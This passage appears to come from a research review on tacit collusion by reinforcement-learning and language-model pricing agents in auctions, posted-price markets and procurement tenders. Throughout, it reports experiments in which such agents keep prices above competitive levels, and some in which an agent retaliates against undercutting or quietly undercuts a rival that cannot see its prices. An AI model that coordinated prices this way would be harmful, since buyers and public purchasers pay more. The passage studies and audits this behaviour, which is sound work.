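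Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, reached a more reassuring result. Each seller in their game chooses either a fair price b or a high price αb (α here is a markup, not the learning rate). With two equal sellers, each earns b/2 if both choose the fair price and αb/2 if both choose the high one. If they choose differently, the seller with the fair price earns b and the other earns nothing. For any α between 1 and 2, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sellers earn more at the high price than at the fair one, but each can earn still more by undercutting the other.

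The experiment used five kinds of agent. An ε-greedy agent tracks the average profit from each price and usually picks the price with the higher average. Thompson sampling picks a price according to how likely it is to be the best one, given the results so far. The upper confidence bound method (UCB) adds a bonus to the estimate of any price it has rarely tried. A deep Q-network uses a neural network to estimate the values in a Q-table, and MAPPO uses one to adjust the probability of each price directly. The share of rounds with each outcome was as follows.

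| Agent | Both fair | Both high | One of each | All high, five equal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 72% | 4% | 24% | 1% |
| ε-greedy | 70% | 3% | 27% | 1% |
| MAPPO | 52% | 10% | 38% | 1% |
| Deep Q-network | 37% | 16% | 47% | 2% |
| UCB | 40% | 58% | 2% | 43% |

Some of the "both high" rounds probably happened by chance. The deep Q-networks chose the high price about 40% of the time, and two agents doing that independently would both bid high in 16% of rounds, which is the observed rate. The ε-greedy figures are also close to what two agents would produce if they always preferred the fair price but chose at random 30% of the time, the exploration rate that Sadoune and colleagues list in their settings.

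UCB is different because it involves no randomness. Two identical UCB agents that receive identical profits make identical choices, so one almost never undercuts the other. They end up comparing the profit when both bid the fair price with the profit when both bid the high price, and the second is larger. The effect was much weaker with five sellers of unequal strength, who all chose the high price in only 8% of rounds.

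Several modelling choices could explain the contrast with Tai. Tai's agents can raise their bids one step at a time, while these sellers have to jump from the fair price to the high one together. The reward for coordination is also smaller here. Moving to the high price can at most double each seller's profit, whereas moving from 1/6 to 2/3 quadruples it in Tai's tender.

The agents also differ in what they store from past rounds. Tai's agents receive both sellers' exact bids from the previous round. Three of Sadoune and colleagues' five agents store only their own estimates. The other two, which are neural networks, receive running averages of all past play. Those averages barely change after a single price cut late in training, so the networks can't easily respond to an undercut in the next round. Finally, the percentages in the table are averages over all of training, including the early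 rounds, while Tai reports where the bids ended up.

Sadoune and colleagues conclude that the lowest-price rule generally resists unplanned coordination. Their experiments support this for agents that choose between two prices and have little or imprecise memory, but they don't test a seller that can see the last bid and respond with a price from a wider range.

### One step down, one step back

Agents with no memory of past bids can still end up far from the competitive price if they can move step by step through a range of bids. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) studied ordinary auctions, in which the highest bid wins, with online advertising in mind. Two Q-learning agents each value the item at 1 and choose from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95. They learn only whether they won, and their Q-table has a single row, so they cannot base a bid on what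 happened in a particular earlier round.

Competition should push both bids to 0.95, though with two bidders 0.90 is also an equilibrium, for the same reason that 1/3 is one in Tai's tender. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the losing bid, the agents reached 0.95. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, their bids averaged 0.24 over 1,000 runs of a million auctions each. The procurement equivalent is two suppliers with zero cost and a ceiling of 1 bidding an average of 0.76 instead of 0.05 or 0.10.

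In a procurement version of this mechanism, two suppliers both bid 0.70 and each earns 0.35 on average. One experiments with 0.65, wins every time and earns 0.65, so it switches. The other now earns nothing, so it tries other bids and eventually matches 0.65. Each then earns 0.325 on average, less than at 0.70. The agents' tables still hold a favorable estimate for 0.70 from the earlier period, so the agents drift back, and if they do so at around the same time, the old price is restored. Bids keep moving up and down within a range of high prices.

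The mechanism depends on the undercutter lowering its bid by only one step. In a first-price tender, an agent earns most by winning narrowly, so when the loser catches up, the two meet again at a nearby bid. In a second-price tender, the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it is paid, so nothing keeps that bid close to its rival's, and the two tend to meet again at much more competitive bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations, for example by letting agents experiment only with neighboring bids and by starting them at a collusive price, but neither change removed the difference between the two formats. They also ran 100 million auctions in which the agents never stopped exploring, and first-price bids remained far from competitive, so the result isn't just due to agents stopping their experiments too soon.

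The result depends on what the agents are told. Banchio and Skrzypacz next let each bidder see its rival's bid after the auction, much as Google began to do when it changed its advertising auctions to first-price in 2019. The agents could then work out what every possible bid would have earned and update the whole table each time, and bids became almost fully competitive. In the procurement example, a supplier that loses at 0.70 and learns that the winner bid 0.65 can work out that 0.70 now earns nothing. It lowers its estimate for 0.70 accordingly and no longer tends to return to the old price.

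Many tenders already supply this information. A program could make the whole calculation after a US bid opening, although a winner may not be able to learn from an EU award notice how much higher it could have bid. But whether disclosure helps the buyer depends on the software. Tai's agents also see both bids, yet they bid high. They use the bids as a memory to react to and still update only one cell at a time. Banchio and Skrzypacz themselves warn that bidders could respond to greater disclosure by switching to programs that remember recent bids, which might collude more easily.

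In another of their experiments, the agents coordinated more often on the best price for themselves when the options included bids so low that they amounted to not taking part. During random play, an ambitious bid is more likely to win if the rival sometimes stays out, so the agent rates that bid more highly. A supplier's freedom to skip a tender could have the same effect.

### Different algorithms and bidders with limited budgets

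Banchio and Skrzypacz's result relies on giving the agents very high starting estimates. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) reproduced it in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* with every estimate starting at 100, more than an agent could ever earn. When they started the estimates at zero and kept exploration constant, the same two agents converged to the competitive bid. Making the agents put less weight on future earnings also moved bids towards the competitive level.

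Bichler and colleagues then paired Q-learning with Exp3, an algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards the bids that have earned the most. Bids became competitive, though this took longer than when both bidders used Exp3. Most other pairings of different algorithms gave the same result, and the exceptions involved Q-learning against UCB or ε-greedy. The researchers also tested auctions in which three bidders each drew a new private value every round, which is closer to a tender with varying costs. Exp3 agents learned the competitive strategy in these auctions within ten million rounds.

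In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) study sellers who post prices, including the case where the cheapest seller wins the whole market, as in a tender. They prove that a class of algorithms that rarely choose an option with a clearly worse average record, including Exp3, ends up at or next to the competitive price. In their experiments, high prices lasted only when a few sellers all ran the same version of UCB or Q-learning. Rival suppliers that each build their own tool therefore seem less able to coordinate in this way than rivals that buy the same one.

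In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2026) varied ten features of Q-learning auctions at once to see which mattered most. Going from two bidders to four raised the seller's revenue by 21% of its average, more than any other change. Learning rates and exploration schedules had little effect. Revenue was lower when bidders were more patient, as the theory of repeated auctions would suggest.

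One of Rawat's results conflicts with Banchio and Skrzypacz's finding that hindsight updating restores competition. Agents that updated only the bid they had made produced slightly more revenue than agents that updated every bid in hindsight, and Rawat's estimates imply that this was true even in first-price auctions. Rawat averages over many combinations of starting values, exploration rules and numbers of bidders, so both studies can be right about their own settings, but hindsight updating may not restore competition everywhere.

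Rawat also tested the budget-pacing programs that are common in online advertising. A pacing program lowers its bids when it is spending too fast and raises them when it has money left over. Its bids can look suppressed even though nobody is coordinating, and the remedy is a bigger budget. Suppliers face a similar limit because they have only so many crews and machines. A contractor that is nearly fully booked has good reason to bid high because winning today's job could mean turning down a better one next month. If several contractors are busy at once, their bids will all rise together, and an outsider could easily mistake this for tacit collusion.

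*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* found that learning agents in simulated power auctions sustained high prices particularly when the network was congested. Congestion limits which generators can serve an area, so an agent may face fewer rivals than the size of the market suggests.

### Collusion or failed learning?

The best-known evidence that learning agents punish each other comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020). The paper studied two sellers that post prices and remember the last price each one set. Prices settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both raised their prices again. The researchers interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment.

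In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market and found the same pattern. A one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then switched off learning and examined what the agents would do in every possible situation.

The supposed punishment for undercutting was indiscriminate, because when the researchers forced an agent to raise its price, its rival also cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In nine pairs out of ten, the agents would eventually return to the same prices from any starting point, so we can learn little about why they return from seeing them do so after an undercut.

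The response also failed to deter the most profitable deviations. The researchers computed each agent's best plan against its rival's fixed strategy, allowing for the rival's reactions, and found that it would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already doing as well as they could. For five pairs trained longer, under the original stopping rule, the best plan would still have raised profits by an average of 10.4%. The agents' strategy table could hold an effective threat, since the researchers could write one into it by hand. But when agents faced a scripted rival that would keep prices high until somebody undercut and then compete forever, 77% undercut it within four periods.

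This is strong evidence that these high prices don't come from a cartel held together by threats, at least for this algorithm in this market. It isn't evidence that prices would fall on their own. The agents keep bidding high because they have stopped trying more profitable plans.

Other learned strategies do appear to punish undercutting. The algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), trained in a simulated market with only a few possible prices, charges the monopoly price if both firms did so in the previous round. If its rival undercuts, it drops to the competitive price, and it can later return to the monopoly price. That makes undercutting unprofitable, so high prices are an equilibrium between two such algorithms.

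Tai's agents could belong to either group. In the run that Tai shows in detail, one agent bids 1/6 if it bid 2/3 in the previous round and its rival undercut it at 1/2. A single round of this retaliation would deter the undercut, provided both agents then went back to 2/3. The undercutter gains 1/6 in the round when it cuts, but in the next round it can earn at most 1/12 instead of 1/3, a loss of about 0.24 after discounting. But Tai calls this evidence only suggestive, and it comes from one row of one agent's table. Forcing an undercut in all 100 runs would show how common the response is, and forcing an increase would show whether the agents distinguish a cut from any other unexpected bid.

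The number of possible prices also matters here. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. With the amount of training held fixed, the index fell from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.23 with 200. Tai's sellers have seven possible prices. Bids in a real tender can usually differ by a dollar or less, so a test with much smaller gaps between prices would be more informative than further runs with the same seven.

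A more practical objection is that learning takes too long. At one tender a day, Tai's 100,000 rounds would take 274 years, and agents that explore at random would lose a lot of money along the way, so a firm would have to train its agent in simulation before letting it bid. But agents trained separately don't coordinate well. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had earlier found a similar drop, and their agents coordinated again only after tens of thousands more periods of learning.

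Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which agents that remembered only their own last price did collude with agents they had not trained against. A software supplier could also train copies of one program against each other and sell them to competing firms, whose agents would then have already learned to collude with each other. Language models do not need this period of training against each other.

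An auditor may not need to know what the agents have learned. Hartline and colleagues, whose work Rawat cites, propose to audit algorithms by their calibrated regret. For each bid an agent used, the auditor calculates how much more the agent would have earned by consistently making some other bid in the same auctions, with rivals' bids unchanged. In Tai's tender, an agent that always ties at 2/3 earns 1/3 per round and would have earned 1/2 by bidding 1/2 each time, so its regret is 1/6 per round. At either profitable competitive equilibrium, its regret would be zero. The test identifies bids that don't make sense as competition without distinguishing poor learners from tacit colluders, which is reasonable if the main concern is what the buyer pays.

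An auditor applying the test would need to know the supplier's costs to calculate what a lower bid would have earned. Low regret also doesn't guarantee low prices if regret is measured in the ordinary way, against the best single bid. Rawat describes a result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025) in which one firm uses any algorithm with no regret of this kind and the other maximises its own revenue. Prices end up near the monopoly level, although neither firm threatens the other.

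### People and petrol stations

Tai's pairs of programs averaged 60% of the ceiling, a little more than the 50% that silent pairs of students reached in the Exeter experiment. But the students reached that level in fewer than 30 rounds, and they could undercut in much smaller steps. Tai's groups of three also stayed further above cost than the students' groups of four, but this doesn't show that extra rivals affect programs less than people, because the lowest profitable price on Tai's grid is already about 17% of the ceiling.

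Werner (2021), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, made a cleaner comparison by having people and Q-learning programs set posted prices in the same experimental market. In markets with two firms, prices stayed level or rose as more firms used programs. With three firms, programs weakened competition when most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced. Werner trained the programs in simulation beforehand, so the comparison leaves out the cost of training.

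The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Rawat reports that Assad and colleagues found margins 9% to 28% higher after stations adopted algorithmic pricing. The 28% increase was in two-station local markets where both stations had adopted it. When only one had, margins didn't change, which is hard to explain if the software simply helps each station judge demand.

Assad and colleagues couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. They also couldn't observe what the programs had learned, or whether they learned at all. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* cites a survey in which only 27% of companies that sell repricing software for online shops said their algorithms learn on their own. A simple rule such as "match the station across the road" might also raise margins.

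Petrol stations can also see each other's prices and change their own several times a day, so rivals respond to a price cut within hours and it wins few customers in the meantime. A supplier that undercuts in a sealed tender wins the whole contract before its rivals can react. The petrol evidence makes it more plausible that pricing software can soften competition between a few close rivals. The evidence on learning agents in sealed bidding still comes from simulations.

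## Do language-model agents bid high when they cannot communicate?

Pairs of language-model agents often keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. They do so within a few hundred rounds, whereas learning agents in the earlier simulations needed 100,000 or more. But in sealed-bid auctions with GPT-4, changing one clause of the instructions brought bids back to about the competitive level. Most of the models tested also don't retaliate when a rival undercuts them, so their high prices often look more like a general tendency to price high than like tacit collusion.

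### From one round to the next

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms. A language model has no memory between calls, so each prompt has to contain all the agent's information about its market. Each round's prompt starts with an instruction to maximise long-run profit, followed by the firm's unit cost, a price that no customer would exceed, and a record of the last 100 rounds with both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit. It also includes two short files, one of plans and one of insights, that the model wrote in the previous round.

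The model writes down its observations, rewrites both files and ends with a number, which the surrounding software submits as the price. The instructions don't mention collusion, price wars or the fact that the rival is also a program. A supplier could use the same loop for tenders by replacing the sales record with the results of earlier bid openings.

A Q-learning agent has to discover by trial and error that undercutting wins customers, but GPT-4 already learned this from its training data. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents with no market history whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, the agents answered yes 20 times out of 20. In a market with no rival, GPT-4 found a nearly optimal price within 100 rounds in all three runs. The model's parameters never change during the experiment, so any learning takes place in the text. In a further test without a rival, all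 12 runs reached the monopoly price when the agent kept its two files, but only 6 did when the researchers erased both files after every round.

Each run lasts 300 rounds, which is very short by the standards of Q-learning but equals 25 years of monthly tenders. Fish and colleagues measure prices over the last 50 rounds, although a supplier that adopted such an agent today would care more about the first 20.

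### One clause in the instructions

Fish and colleagues ran their main pricing experiment 21 times with each of two instructions. One was not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other was a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Agents set prices above the competitive level of 1.47 with both instructions. They charged an average of 1.69 with the reminder. With the profitability instruction, they charged more and earned profits close to those of a monopolist, who would charge 1.92.

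They also ran 24 first-price auctions of 300 rounds each, using the set-up of Banchio and Skrzypacz. Two GPT-4 agents bid for an item worth the same fixed amount, v, to both. After each round, each agent learned whether it had won and what bid would have been enough to win. In half of the runs, they told the agents that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits for the winner, and in the other half that higher bids are more likely to win. The agents' average profit was 0.115v with the first wording and 0.006v with the second.

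The two agents' combined profit in each round is v minus the winning bid, so the average winning bid was about 0.77v with the first wording and 0.99v with the second. Competition would produce a winning bid of v or one cent less. In an equivalent procurement auction, where two suppliers have no costs and the price ceiling is 1, the average winning price would be 0.23 with the first wording and 0.01 with the second. Even 0.23 is well below the equivalent price of 0.76 for Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning agents, and below the halfway point that silent pairs of students reached in the Exeter experiment.

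Both clauses are true, and a supplier could write either one without any thought of collusion. The agents also received enough information to work out what other bids would have earned. That kind of feedback made Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents competitive, but it didn't make GPT-4 competitive when the instructions stressed low payments. The auctions used a 2023 model and only 12 runs for each wording, so they are better evidence that wording matters than of how much a current model would overcharge.

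Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing game, but not the auctions, with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the instruction that had produced the higher prices. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79, which is 71% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profits were only 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A few runs with prices so high that they reduced the firms' profits may explain the gap, since the median price was lower, at 1.72, and the median profit was higher.

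The consultancy Keystone found no such effect. It ran two-firm markets with GPT-4o and o3-mini, and prices settled at the competitive level. Keystone attributes the difference from Fish and colleagues' results to its use of newer models and longer runs. But GPT-5.2 is newer than both models Keystone tested and still priced high, so the age of the model can't be the whole explanation.

### More bidders in a Dutch auction

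In the NeurIPS workshop paper *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, Tolety (2025) tested several language models in a repeated Dutch auction without letting them communicate, and varied the number of bidders. When the bidders in a Dutch auction are sellers, the payout rises step by step until one of them accepts it and gets the job. Waiting raises the payout but risks a rival accepting first. Prices were above the competitive level when there were few bidders and fell to that level as the number grew.

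Tolety also derives a threshold for when a high payout can last. A bidder compares what it gains by accepting early today with what it loses if its rivals stop waiting in later auctions. A high payout is harder to sustain with more bidders, as in the simple tender described earlier.

Tolety's simulations fit this theory, but prices would also fall if the models didn't consider the future at all. If each bidder has a 10% chance of accepting early in any auction, for whatever reason, at least one will do so in 19% of auctions with two bidders and 41% with five. Tolety does find that some models' patience tracked the theoretical incentives, while others coordinated on an obvious moment to accept.

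In theory, a single Dutch auction is equivalent to a sealed-bid auction in which the winner is paid its bid, because each bidder in effect chooses one payout and learns nothing useful until the auction ends. The two tasks are less alike for a language model, which submits one number in a sealed tender but must decide repeatedly whether to wait in a Dutch auction, where the posted payouts also give it a ready list of prices to settle on. Bidders in a Dutch auction also never learn what payouts the losers were waiting for, whereas every bid is made public at a US bid opening. In a sealed tender, a supplier can therefore use a high losing bid to invite others to raise theirs, which it can't do in a Dutch auction.

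### Written warnings about price wars

Fish and colleagues argue that their pricing agents avoid undercutting partly because they expect it to start a price war. They split the agents' plans from the main experiment into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. They classified 221 of these as being about avoiding one, using a measure of similarity in meaning. About 60% of the 221 came from agents given the instruction that led to higher prices.

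To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a warning about price wars, and emptied its insights file. The agent then set its price again, with everything else unchanged. Across 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original runs. When the researchers inserted plans to undercut instead, prices fell by 0.038. They emptied the insights file in both cases, so emptying it can't alone explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

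This is good evidence that the written plans affect the next price, but weaker evidence that concern about price wars explains the high prices. Only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war, and inserting a warning raised the price by less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The warning also had a smaller effect on agents with the higher-price instruction. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that these agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, but the effect may also be smaller because prices that are already high have less room to rise.

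Another of their experiments suggests the link is weaker. In theory, bidders that care less about the future are more tempted to undercut. Fish and colleagues took the instruction that had led to an average price of 1.689 and added that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, but the average price over 12 runs barely changed, at 1.685. The instruction didn't say how much to discount the future, so a fairly patient agent could have followed it without changing its price. Still, the result provides no evidence that the agents were weighing the immediate gain from undercutting against later losses, as the theory describes.

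Fish and colleagues also found that, with the higher-price instruction, an agent's price was about 0.01 lower when its rival's price in the previous round was 0.10 lower. They interpret this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment. But Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that a firm in the same game that cares only about current profit would respond to a price cut of 0.10 by lowering its own price by 0.029 to 0.044. They also found the same pattern in a model they had told to consider only the current round. The correlation therefore can't show that agents are punishing undercutting.

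### Forcing an agent to undercut

Tran and Yu ran a more direct test. They copied a market in the middle of a run, including the agents' histories and written notes, and forced one agent in the copy to undercut for one round. They compared its rival's later prices in the copy and the original. If both firms charge 1.81 and the undercutter drops to 1.63, a rival that charges 1.63 in the next round has matched the cut in full. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if the rival cuts its price by more than would maximise its current profit and the undercutter does not gain overall.

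Of the nine untrained language models in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 met this standard. It matched a 10% price cut in full, whereas a firm looking only at current profit would have matched about 37% of it. A version of GPT-5.2 that considered only the current round responded less strongly, which suggests that considering future rounds contributed to the full match.

Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Average profit was 14% above the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance. The average price was above even the monopoly price, so high prices did not reliably indicate that the firms were benefiting. The sessions lasted 100 to 150 rounds, at most half as long as those of Fish and colleagues, and prices in two of them were still falling at round 100. Tran and Yu also could not establish that undercutting GPT-5.2 loses money, because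 the measured gains varied too much.

The other models seem to have set high prices for simpler reasons. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, the competitive and monopoly prices also rose tenfold. An agent with a real strategy should have kept its price at the same relative position between the two. In six of the seven cases they tested with open-weight models (models that anyone can download), the price did not stay there, which suggests that the agents were anchoring on particular numbers. The models' responses were also a poor guide to their behavior. Some open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

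A supplier might train a model further on the profits it earns instead of using it as sold. Tran and Yu did this with small open-weight models and then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The results for their main model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, depended on which rival it had faced in training.

| Rival during training | Prices between two copies | Response to a 10% cut | Effect on the undercutter |
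|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About competitive | None | No clear gain or loss |
| One that copies its last price | Far above competitive in all three runs | None | Gains |
| One that often undercuts | Far above competitive in seven of nine runs | Matches it in full in the main run | Loses in four of nine runs |

An agent that trains against a rival that copies its prices learns that undercutting is unprofitable. It never learns to respond to an undercut, because that rival never undercuts first. Two such agents keep prices high, although either could cut its price by 10% and keep the extra profit. An agent that trains against a frequent undercutter learns to match cuts, so two copies of it can sometimes keep each other's prices high. In the main runs, both kinds of pair charged about twice their cost and earned nearly the same profits. They would look alike in price records but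 respond very differently to a new supplier that undercut them.

None of the language models learned on its own to wage a costly price war, although doing so would have deterred the undercutting rival and earned the model more. The main model tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities per run. When the researchers inserted price wars into one in ten of its responses, it learned to wage them, but mostly in situations like those where the researchers had inserted them. The models were small, so larger ones might learn more general strategies.

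### From posted prices to tenders

Matching a rival's price is a weak punishment in a tender. Suppose two suppliers with no costs both bid 0.70, so each expects 0.35 per tender. One then bids 0.69 and wins the whole contract. Its rival matches that bid in every later tender, so they tie and each expects 0.345. The undercutter gains 0.34 in the first tender and loses 0.005 in each later one, and those losses total only 0.095 with a discount factor of 0.95. To deter such a small undercut, the rival would have to respond with a much lower bid, as in the price wars that Tran and Yu's models did not learn unaided.

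Undercutting is also more tempting in a tender. In Fish and colleagues' pricing game, customers don't all switch to the cheaper product, and the game's demand formula implies that undercutting a rival at the monopoly price raises a firm's profit by at most about a fifth. In a tender, a supplier that undercuts a tied bid by a cent nearly doubles its expected profit.

Language models can still keep prices high when the cheapest seller wins everything. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested them in a market with identical products, which closely resembles a lowest-price tender with equal and constant costs. Some agents, like those of Fish and colleagues, read the full record of both sellers' prices before setting a price each round. These agents could sustain prices well above the competitive level. Other agents received only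 a summary of their past results and, every 25 rounds, chose a range of prices and a probability for each. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level.

A supplier's agent in a US tender would resemble the agents that kept prices high, because it would submit one bid at a time and could read every earlier bid. Bichler and colleagues suggest that such agents may pass up a profitable undercut because they expect the rival to respond with lower prices in the future. If neither agent tests that expectation, prices can stay high even when the rival would not have retaliated.

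### Private costs and the missing experiment

Suppliers' costs differ and change from one contract to the next, so a test of tacit collusion needs models that can bid competitively when they know only their own costs. At least one model can do this in the equivalent auctions for buyers. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested five models in several auction formats where each bidder knew only its own value for the item. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as auction theory predicts. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, deviated from the theory several times more than people do. If a model like GPT-5-mini bid high in repeated tenders, it would be less likely that it had failed to work out the competitive bid.

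However, skill in one kind of auction doesn't guarantee competitive prices in another. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) describes markets with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all played by the same model. Each trader knew only its own cost or value. The competitive price was $2.00, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro the average price was between $2.18 and $2.26 in the last four of five rounds. With GPT-5.4, prices were sometimes below $2.00, and the market completed only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round instead of the expected six, partly because agents kept improving their offers by a cent without closing a deal. Struski and colleagues point out that this makes high prices harder to attribute to collusion.

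Some current models make the opposite mistake and charge too little. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in repeated sealed-bid auctions in which sellers had private costs and each customer chose the offer with the best combination of features and price. Even the best model earned less than a third of the profit possible with hindsight. More reasoning effort led models to win more customers but also to charge those customers less than they could have. The experiment shares many features with procurement, but each language model competed against three simple rule-based programs, so it can't show what happens when several language models bid against one another.

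*Algorithmic Collusion in Construction Bidding* (Heo, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) simulates reinforcement-learning agents, not language models. *Large Language Models in Construction Bidding* tests language models and finds that small changes in wording sometimes led to higher bids that resembled collusion. Its evidence comes from the bids and the models' written plans, which can't show how a rival would respond to being undercut.

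No published experiment appears to have put several current language models with private costs into a repeated lowest-price tender and then forced one to undercut the others. The buying auctions with GPT-4 have the rules closest to those of a tender, and their arithmetic applies exactly. Their wording transfers less well, because a "low bid" favors the bidders in a buying auction but the buyer in a tender, and a model may have learned very different advice about construction tenders from its training data.

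The posted-price results apply best to frequent purchases of a standard product from two suppliers with similar, stable costs. When costs vary, an agent that sees a low bid can't tell whether its rival is undercutting or can do that job cheaply. The agent will start price wars by mistake if it retaliates against every low bid, but its rival can undercut without punishment if it never retaliates. Fish and colleagues kept both firms' costs constant throughout their experiments, so neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5.2 faced this problem.

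## What strengthens or breaks coordination among language-model agents?

Language-model agents keep prices highest when the sellers are few, patient and able to see each other's prices. Mixing models from different companies has no consistent effect, because some models raise a market's price and others lower it. When agents can send messages, many propose fixing prices outright, though they don't always keep their promises. Nearly all of this evidence comes from posted-price markets and two-sided auctions, so it applies to tenders only by analogy.

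### Patience and information

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same simulated market as Fish and colleagues, where two competing firms would charge 1.47 and a monopolist 1.92. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter open-weight reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model. The researchers ran each pairing 10 times, stopping each run once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

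| The two sellers | Average price | Rise over competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, both see all prices | 1.80 | 22% |
| As above, but one has a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model against Q-learning, still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Language model against Q-learning, no longer learning | 1.51 | 2% |
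| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |

The prompt gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents a discount factor of 0. Both sellers still used the same model, so the drop from 22% to between 7% and 10% came from giving them different horizons or different data. Pairing two different models made almost no difference to the price, although the pair took more than twice as long to settle. However, the two models were closely related, since DeepSeek had trained both to imitate R1.

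In one run with unequal data, the agent that could see both prices tried raising its own to 1.65. Its rival, which could not see the increase, stayed at 1.60. The better-informed agent then cut its price to 1.55 and kept the extra customers, because its rival couldn't detect the undercutting.

Keppo and colleagues also derive how patient sellers must be when a rival might miss a price cut. For a tender with two bidders who have equal, known costs and share the work at the ceiling, their condition becomes

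δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ),

where ρ is the chance that the rival notices an undercut. The threshold is 0.50 if the rival always notices, 0.67 if it notices half the time and 0.80 if it notices a quarter of the time. Bidders in monthly tenders could easily be that patient, so in theory an occasional missed undercut would not stop them. The agents in the experiment were more sensitive to missing data than this calculation suggests, perhaps because the agent without data had no high price to copy in the first place.

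The pairs with a Q-learning program never settled. Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learning can't interpret a language model's cooperative signals. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learning programs from separate training runs also coordinate badly with each other. The mixed pairs may therefore have failed to settle because the two agents had never adapted to each other.

### Models from four companies

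*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested differences between models more directly. Four firms set prices for 200 rounds, using cheap models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Lee ran 20 markets for each combination below. Where two models competed, each controlled two firms. The profit index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

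| Models in the market | Profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 |
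| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The average profit index was 0.40 in the single-model markets and 0.31 in the mixed ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee concludes that mixing doesn't reduce collusion by itself. But prices averaged 2.08 across the table's single-model rows and 1.72 across its mixed rows, so buyers did pay less when the sellers' models differed. Most of the gap comes from GPT, whose prices drifted above the monopoly level when every seller used it. Among the combinations without GPT, the averages were 1.90 and 1.82.

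The price at which these markets settled depended heavily on the opening price. Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 in every run and Claude at exactly 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude mostly stopped changing theirs. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, they lowered their price in the next round only about one time in five. Markets with Gemini in them tended to settle at a higher price because they had started higher. In four of the 20 Gemini-only markets, prices settled at their opening level of 3.00, and the firms earned less than half of the competitive profit. It is hard to call this a cartel held together by threats, and it fits Tran and Yu's finding that most models don't punish undercutting.

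The models that followed Gemini also earned more than Gemini did. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, it charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula gives a DeepSeek firm about 27% more sales than a Gemini firm. In a lowest-price tender, the Gemini firms would win nothing, so they would have a much stronger reason to respond. Lee's finding that the followers earn more probably depends on customers not all buying from the cheapest seller.

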